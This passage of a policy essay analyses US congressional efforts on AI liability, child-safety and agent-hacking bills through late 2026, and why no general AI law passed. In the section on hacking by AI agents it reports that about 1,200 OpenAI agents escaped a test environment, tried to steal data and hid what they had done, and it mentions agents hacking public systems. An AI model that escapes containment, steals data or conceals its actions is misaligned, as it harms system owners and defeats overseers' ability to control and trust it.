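The woman on warfarin would no longer have to argue about whether a chatbot is a product. To prove careless design, she would have to show that a reasonable alternative, such as checking answers against a database of drug interactions, would have reduced the risk, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable." The bill counts a system's unexpected behaviors as part of its design, so the developer could not avoid liability just by saying that it never intended the chatbot to give false advice. A court could order the developer to pay her lawyers' fees. Terms of service could not waive her rights or unreasonably limit the developer's liability. She would have four years to sue from when she discovered,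 or should have discovered, the harm and its cause.

She would still have to prove that the advice caused her bleeding. If she sued over inadequate warnings, she would also have to show that the developer knew of the risk or should have foreseen it, and the developer would not be liable if the risk was obvious to an ordinary user. The bill has no provision on Section 230, so the developer could still try that defense, and Congress cannot remove a First Amendment defense by statute.

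In 2023, Altman had asked for a framework that divided responsibility. The AI LEAD Act does this by separating developers from "deployers," the people or companies that operate a system. A hospital offering someone else's chatbot would generally be liable only if it substantially changed or deliberately misused the system, or if the developer could not be made to pay. States could keep or pass stronger protections.

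In the announcement from Sen. Josh Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, Durbin argued that the bill would "force AI companies to develop their products with safety in mind." The Senate Judiciary Committee said that the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, supported the bill. The association's members would gain business from it, much as Marcus had predicted. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argued that this bill and S. 2938, the testing bill Hawley introduced with Blumenthal the same day, would set back American AI and the economy.

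The bill's definition of AI could cover a great many ordinary programs, because it includes software that uses "statistical or symbolic models" to make recommendations. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg pointed out that the bill would also apply to harm that occurred before it became law, as long as the person sued afterward. That would help families whose children had already died, but it would hold companies to a standard that did not exist when they acted.

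The Senate referred the bill to the Judiciary Committee the day it was introduced, and wtfvote.us' *AI LEAD Act* lists no action after that. Durbin was the committee's senior Democrat and Hawley sat on it, but Republicans controlled its agenda.

### The GUARD Act

The GUARD Act, which had no private right of action, got further. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced it on October 28, 2025, with Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, and two Democrats, Warner and Chris Murphy of Connecticut. It would ban companies from offering minors AI companions, meaning chatbots that simulate personal relationships or emotional interactions. Mollenkamp reported that companies would have to verify users' ages and would face criminal penalties if their chatbots engaged in sexually explicit conduct with minors or urged them to harm themselves.

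Hawley and Blumenthal, two of the Senate's leading advocates of lawsuits, left them out of a bill they hoped to pass. When reporters asked about letting families sue, Hawley said other ways of enforcing the rules were needed, and Blumenthal agreed. But Roll Call (2025) reported that Blumenthal also cited the omission when he urged technology companies to support the bill, which he called "incredibly modest."

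The Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the GUARD Act on April 30, 2026, according to Sen. Josh Hawley's office (*Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). The bill still needed to pass the Senate and the House. The House approved its own package of child-safety bills. That August, as another set of Senate bills on children and chatbots left committee, several senators called the House package "toothless," Law360 reported in *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

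The GUARD Act would do little for the woman on warfarin. It would require every chatbot to tell all users, including adults, that it is not a human or a licensed professional. The notice might stop her from trusting the advice, but if she trusted it anyway, the company could use the notice against her in court.

### Hacking by AI agents

By autumn 2026 Hawley was also worried about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. In one incident, about 1,200 OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment, tried to steal data and concealed what they had done, according to a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). Federal law against hacking, mainly the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, already allows prosecutions and private lawsuits. But an agent may do something that nobody at the company intended. According to Roll Call, Paul Ohm, a Georgetown University law professor,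 told Hawley's subcommittee on September 30 that the need to prove intent could limit such laws, since Congress had written that standard for people.

Hawley and Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act would amend that law. By one account, people who operate an AI agent would face criminal and civil liability if they knew it would recklessly cause hacking damage. Developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that their agent could hack. Murphy said executives could go to prison.

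Hawley had spoken of punishing "reckless" design, which usually means ignoring a risk one knows about. "Should have known" is a lower standard that can cover mere carelessness. It is common in lawsuits but unusual for serious crimes, so the bill's criminal provisions may prove harder to defend than its civil ones. Ohm urged Congress to go further on civil liability by making AI developers strictly liable. He also thought state law and the Federal Trade Commission's powers against unfair and deceptive practices could already support some cases, which was roughly Altman's position in 2023.

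The Nextgov reporter Edward Graham (2026) wrote in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* that the senators had introduced the bill by October 1. That left three months before the bill would expire. It would not help the woman on warfarin, because no computer had been hacked.

On October 7, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026). After Democrats won both chambers in November, they began preparing bills on company liability for the Congress that starts in January 2027, according to a Reuters report relayed by EconoTimes in *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

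## Why Congress passed no general AI law: four explanations and the evidence

Nobody in Congress turned the 2023 licensing plan for advanced AI into a bill, and the bills on testing and lawsuits had not become law by December 2026. People involved in the debate give four explanations. Some think Congress was right to hold back. Others blame companies for asking for regulation and then resisting particular rules. Others blame a dispute over whether federal law should override state law, and still others blame Senate procedures and party leaders for stopping popular bills.

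### Holding back was right

Kennedy warned in May 2023 that Congress might be "plunging in with enthusiasm" on a subject it did not understand. Colorado's experience gives the worry some support. The state passed a broad law against discrimination by AI systems in 2024, but legislators postponed it the next year because they could not agree on how to fix it. Kennedy was not arguing for inaction, however. He went on to suppose that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might kill everyone, and he asked the witnesses which rules to write.

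Cruz developed a fuller case after he became chair of the Senate Commerce Committee in January 2025. He credited light regulation in the 1990s for American dominance of the internet and contrasted that approach with Europe's more cautious one. He also saw AI as an economic and ideological race with China. If he is right, a bad federal rule could do more harm than a late one, because Congress seldom repeals what it enacts and a country that loses its lead may not get it back.

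House Speaker Mike Johnson and President Trump took a harder line in September 2026. Johnson said AI companies "can self-police, they can self-regulate," according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). He warned that the country would lose its edge over China under a moratorium on development. Trump called the issue a "hoax" and wrote that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies. In another post, which Solender quoted, he asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them.

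Johnson's point about a moratorium did not apply to the main bipartisan bills, which would have let development continue while requiring tests, disclosure or a kill switch. China's own rules also weaken the comparison with China. Since August 2023, it has required many companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering generative AI to the public. Those rules mainly concern political content, but Chinese companies have worked under them and are still the competitors that Cruz worries about.

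Hawley and Blumenthal rejected self-policing that month, calling industry-led evaluations inadequate in their letter. They wrote that AI agents hacking into public systems had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage they could do. The incidents count against Johnson's position because the companies involved were already testing their models, but the incidents don't show that federal tests would have worked better. OpenAI's agents escaped during a test, so a government check just before release would have come too late. Rules on how companies contain their experiments might have helped.

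A belief in restraint can explain the lack of a law only if the people who hold it can block bills. In 2025 and 2026 Johnson controlled the House agenda and Trump could veto a bill. The Senate is harder to explain this way. By September 2026 Cruz and the majority leader, John Thune of South Dakota, were negotiating a safety bill, and *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* (Touchberry, 2026) described lawmakers as divided on AI even within their own parties.

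### Companies favored rules in general and resisted particular ones

Altman is the usual example. In May 2023 he told the Judiciary subcommittee that he would form "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of ..." On May 8, 2025, he told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing powerful AI would be "disastrous."

Altman's two statements conflict only in part. The license he proposed in 2023 was for future systems more powerful than anything OpenAI then sold, while the approval system he rejected in 2025 might have covered much more. But a license that depends on passing safety tests is a form of prior approval, and by 2025 the models were far closer to the ones he had said should need a license. Altman explained the change at the 2025 hearing, saying he still thought some policy was good but had become more afraid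 that it could go too far. He wanted a single federal framework with a "light touch."

OpenAI's conduct between the hearings fits the same pattern. Time magazine reported in June 2023 that the company had lobbied European officials to weaken parts of the AI Act. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety plans for the largest models, arguing that such rules should be federal. In March 2025 it asked the White House to shield companies from state AI laws if they cooperated voluntarily with the federal government. OpenAI can say that it consistently preferred national rules, but the national arrangement it proposed in 2025 was voluntary.

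Lobbying grew quickly over the same period. OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024, while Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000. Each company spent roughly $3 million in 2025. Meta spent about $24 million in 2024, but that covered all its lobbying, not just AI. OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks money in politics, counted 458 organizations lobbying on AI in 2023 and 648 in 2024.

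Campaign money came later and in larger amounts. In August 2025 investors and executives, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched the political group Leading the Future with more than $100 million in commitments. The group favored one national framework over separate state laws. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which backs candidates who support AI safeguards.

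The companies did not all want the same thing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in the New York Times in June 2025 that a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws was "far too blunt an instrument," and he asked Congress to require developers to disclose how they test for and reduce serious risks. Anthropic already had such policies, so this requirement would have been easier for it to meet than for a company without them. Its support for regulation therefore doesn't prove that it was acting against its interests.

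The evidence that companies caused the deadlock is weaker than the evidence that they wanted to shape the outcome. Disclosure forms show how much a company spent, but not whether the spending changed a senator's position. Nobody introduced a federal licensing bill for advanced models, so companies could not have blocked one, although senators may have left licensing out because they expected opposition. The industry also lost some major disputes, notably over state laws.

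In September 2026, technology executives called publicly for regulation while Trump and Congress held back, as the headline of PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) indicates. Two weeks later, several of them met Trump at the White House and signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities." According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), it made each company responsible for developing its own technology safely and added that "over time, it may make sense" to turn the steps into law. A reporter asked Trump why the public should trust the executives to regulate themselves, and he answered, "Because they're outstanding people." The executives accepted a pledge after calling for regulation, but Trump and Johnson were not offering them anything stricter.

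### Preemption split the supporters of a federal law

Companies and many Republicans wanted federal law to replace a growing number of state laws. Many Democrats and safety groups thought the state laws were the only binding protections Americans had and refused to trade them for something weaker. Both groups could sincerely support a federal AI law and still oppose each other's version.

The first big fight began in May 2025, when the House passed a tax and spending bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, without setting federal safety standards in their place. In the Senate, Cruz rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal funding so it could pass with a simple majority under budget rules. Blackburn negotiated a five-year version with him, then abandoned it because she thought it could still weaken protections for children and for artists'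 voices and likenesses. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voting to keep it.

That vote overstates the opposition to preemption. Cruz himself voted to strike the provision, since the deal had collapsed and the provision was about to lose. The vote was also on preemption without federal rules, so it is weaker evidence of support for a bill that combines preemption with federal rules.

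Republican leaders tried again in the annual defense bill that autumn and failed. On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and put some states' broadband funding at risk. The order could discourage states from legislating, but a president alone cannot override state law, so it also directed officials to draft a preemption bill for Congress.

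On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat who later proposed the CLAIM Act, released a 269-page draft that offered what the moratorium had lacked, federal rules for AI developers in exchange for limits on state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. For three years, states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, though they could still regulate how people use AI.

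Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, and state attorneys general could still enforce the federal standards. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" because it would stop states from responding to harms that Congress had not foreseen. His objection has some force even if preemption is limited to three years, which is a long time in AI. But the draft would also have bound developers in the many states with no such safety law.

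The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* called the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action, but reported that industry, civil society and labor groups all opposed it. By mid-September, Obernolte and Trahan had introduced their bill, and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries of New York, was citing Trahan's work as an example of what his party was doing on AI. But Roll Call found that no AI safety bill had a critical mass of support, and the Obernolte-Trahan bill had not become law by early December.

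Meanwhile, Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were negotiating a Senate draft with stronger federal rules. Stan, relaying a Reuters report, wrote that it would have given developers a duty of care to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could have blocked certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could have challenged those decisions in federal court. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws.

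On September 10, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce the bill the following week. A day later, Gold's *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026) described a dispute over how far the bill should go. Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) reported that the talks had stalled by September 29. Cruz said the committee could not consider a bill until after the election because "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement."

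The negotiators disagreed about who should run the tests as well as about preemption, and Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, stayed outside the talks. She opposed a light-touch law and would not accept preemption if the federal standard was too weak. Her own plan, the subject of Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), gave the government a role in testing. In a September 16 letter to Senate leaders (ARI, 2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups similarly asked for mandatory standards and independent audits that states could add to.

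On September 29, Warner asked the Senate to pass a bill creating an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with power to set enforceable standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if they posed an imminent threat to national security. Cruz objected that the bill gave the board too much authority. He said he would prefer a role for "independent judges" and that any federal standard must also deal with the "patchwork of state laws." He would not accept strong federal rules that left those laws in place, while Cantwell feared that Congress would preempt them without putting strong rules in their place.

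### Senate rules and party leaders stopped bills that had support

Warner told the Senate that no member he had spoken to, from either party, thought Congress could do without action, but one objection stopped his bill. Cruz had also blocked Hawley's Section 230 bill by objecting in December 2023. On September 30, 2026, he alone blocked Blackburn's bill to let people sue over AI deepfakes, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). People who blame procedure see these episodes as a few well-placed politicians preventing votes they might have lost.

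An objection does not prove that a bill had the votes, though. After an objection, sponsors still need floor time and 60 votes, the ordinary route, which leaders of both parties did not use.

Schumer, the Senate majority leader in 2023 and 2024, argued that ordinary hearings would not be enough for AI and organized nine closed "AI Insight Forums" between September and December 2023. At the first, he asked a room that included Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg whether government should have a role in regulating AI, and everyone raised a hand. It was easy to agree because he had not proposed a specific rule. Hawley complained that Schumer had invited the industry's largest companies to advise Congress in private.

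In May 2024 Schumer and three colleagues, two of them Republicans, published a roadmap. They called for at least $32 billion a year for non-defense AI research and asked Senate committees to consider legislation on topics such as testing, transparency and liability, but they did not include a bill. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) argue in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* that holding hearings behind closed doors left the public and the press with little understanding of the proposals or of the need to act. The public hearings of 2023 produced no general law either, so secrecy can hardly be the main cause. The roadmap's vagueness seems more important, because Schumer spent a year building agreement that AI needed attention and did not test whether that agreement extended to any particular rule.

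Schumer blamed Senate Republicans for leaving negotiations, as Hickok and Rotenberg acknowledge. He also needed Republican votes in both chambers. But the Commerce Committee had approved Thune and Klobuchar's bipartisan bill on AI innovation and accountability, which expired without becoming law. Although the bill was milder than the 2023 licensing plan, it would have given Schumer something specific to put to a vote.

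The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, sponsored by Cruz and Klobuchar, is the best test of the complaint about procedure because it became law under the same rules. The act criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent in December 2024, but it expired without a House vote. Its sponsors reintroduced it in January 2025. The Senate passed it again in February, the House approved it 409 to 2 in April, and Trump signed it on May 19.

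The Take It Down Act was easier to pass than a general AI law for several reasons. It dealt with nonconsensual intimate images, a harm that almost nobody defends, and its main duties fell on people who post images and on platforms rather than on AI developers. It created no new agency and no right to sue, and it did not override state AI laws, an issue that divided Congress over later bills. Meta, Google and other large companies supported it. Melania Trump campaigned for it, which gave House Republican leaders a strong reason to schedule a vote. Its sponsor, Ted Cruz, was also the senator most likely to block an AI bill.

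Civil liberties groups warned that platforms would delete lawful material to meet the deadline, but no senator acted on their objections. Cruz's bill and Blackburn's bill both addressed deepfakes, and both came up for unanimous consent. Cruz's relied on prosecutors and the Federal Trade Commission for enforcement. He stopped Blackburn's, which let people sue. Senate rules gave his preferences more weight, but they did not cause the disagreement over enforcement.

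### How the explanations fit together

Procedure explains the failure in 2026 only if leaders refused to allow a vote on a bill that enough members supported. Under the preemption explanation, no such bill existed, because any version that won over one group of supporters lost another. The Senate draft fits the preemption explanation better. Thune controlled the floor and helped negotiate the draft, and Cruz chaired the committee that would have considered it, but they could not agree on terms with Klobuchar. In the House, Johnson's opposition would probably have stopped even a finished bill.

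Procedure and leadership matter more as explanations for 2023 and 2024. Biden wanted legislation, and preemption had not yet become the central dispute, but Schumer did not bring a general AI bill to the floor. The Republican House might well have rejected one. Without a vote, nobody knows how many senators who praised regulation at the hearings would have supported a specific bill.

Trump said the executives were asking for rules that could destroy their companies, but critics say the executives wanted rules that would barely burden them. The voluntary commitment of September 2026 fits the critics' account better. Some of the explanations also reinforce each other. Companies' wish for a single national standard helped make preemption a condition for passing a federal law, and unanimous consent allowed Cruz, who also wanted a single standard, to stop a bill that lacked preemption.

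### The position in December 2026

Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and will take control on January 3, 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wrote in a November 19 letter that they could hold as many as 56 Senate seats and that the Senate was acting "too slowly" on AI (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He asked the candidates for majority leader for a "day-one plan" and suggested a select committee on AI.

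AI's effect on the election is uncertain. Hickok and Rotenberg cite an NBC News exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined AI with data centers, which many people oppose because of electricity bills, so the result does not show that most voters wanted safety tests. The AI policy publication Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also found that the industry's campaign groups did poorly and groups favoring safety rules did well. These results suggest that the size of a political fund is not a reliable measure of its power.

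Cruz had said that his committee could consider an AI bill in the weeks after the election, and Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who cosponsored Warner's bill, had wanted the Senate to focus on AI then. The annual defense bill was another possible route, but the AI-related measure that Hendrix and Jackson link to it concerns export controls, not safety rules for models. No general AI law had passed by December 5. On December 4, Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) still described safeguards as a goal for Democrats.

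The new Congress will test these explanations under different leaders. Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat challenging Schumer for majority leader, has promised to move bills that would require independent evaluation of leading AI companies and make developers liable for the risks they create (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader battle*). If the Senate quickly passes a bill much like Warner's with 60 votes, that would suggest Republican control of the agenda had been blocking a popular idea. If Democratic leaders never schedule a vote, or schedule one and the bill falls short, Cruz and Johnson were not the only obstacles.

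With 56 seats, Democrats would still need at least four Republicans to reach 60 votes. Hawley, Britt and James Lankford of Oklahoma have all sponsored AI bills with Democrats. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) described in September a disclosure bill on which Lankford and Britt joined Coons and Schatz. Even if all three Republicans supported a general law, it would need one more. The case that preemption is the real obstacle would be stronger if that fourth senator demanded that the law override state laws and some Democrats then defected, and weaker if a law passed that left state powers alone.

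Companies will have to respond to actual bills, and their responses will help test the claim that they favor regulation only in general. If they support mandatory outside tests and a government power to block models that fail, that would be evidence against the claim. Opposition to each specific proposal would support it, especially if sponsors then dropped the provisions that companies disliked.

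Trump can still veto any bill Congress passes. A veto that Congress failed to override would show that a belief in restraint alone can stop a law, but not that the belief is correct. Better evidence on that question will come from places with binding rules, such as California and the European Union. If those rules help catch dangerous models or unsafe practices without driving development elsewhere, Cruz's case will be weaker. If companies withhold useful products there and the rules prevent little harm, Congress will have had a better reason to wait than most of the senators at the 2023 hearings thought.
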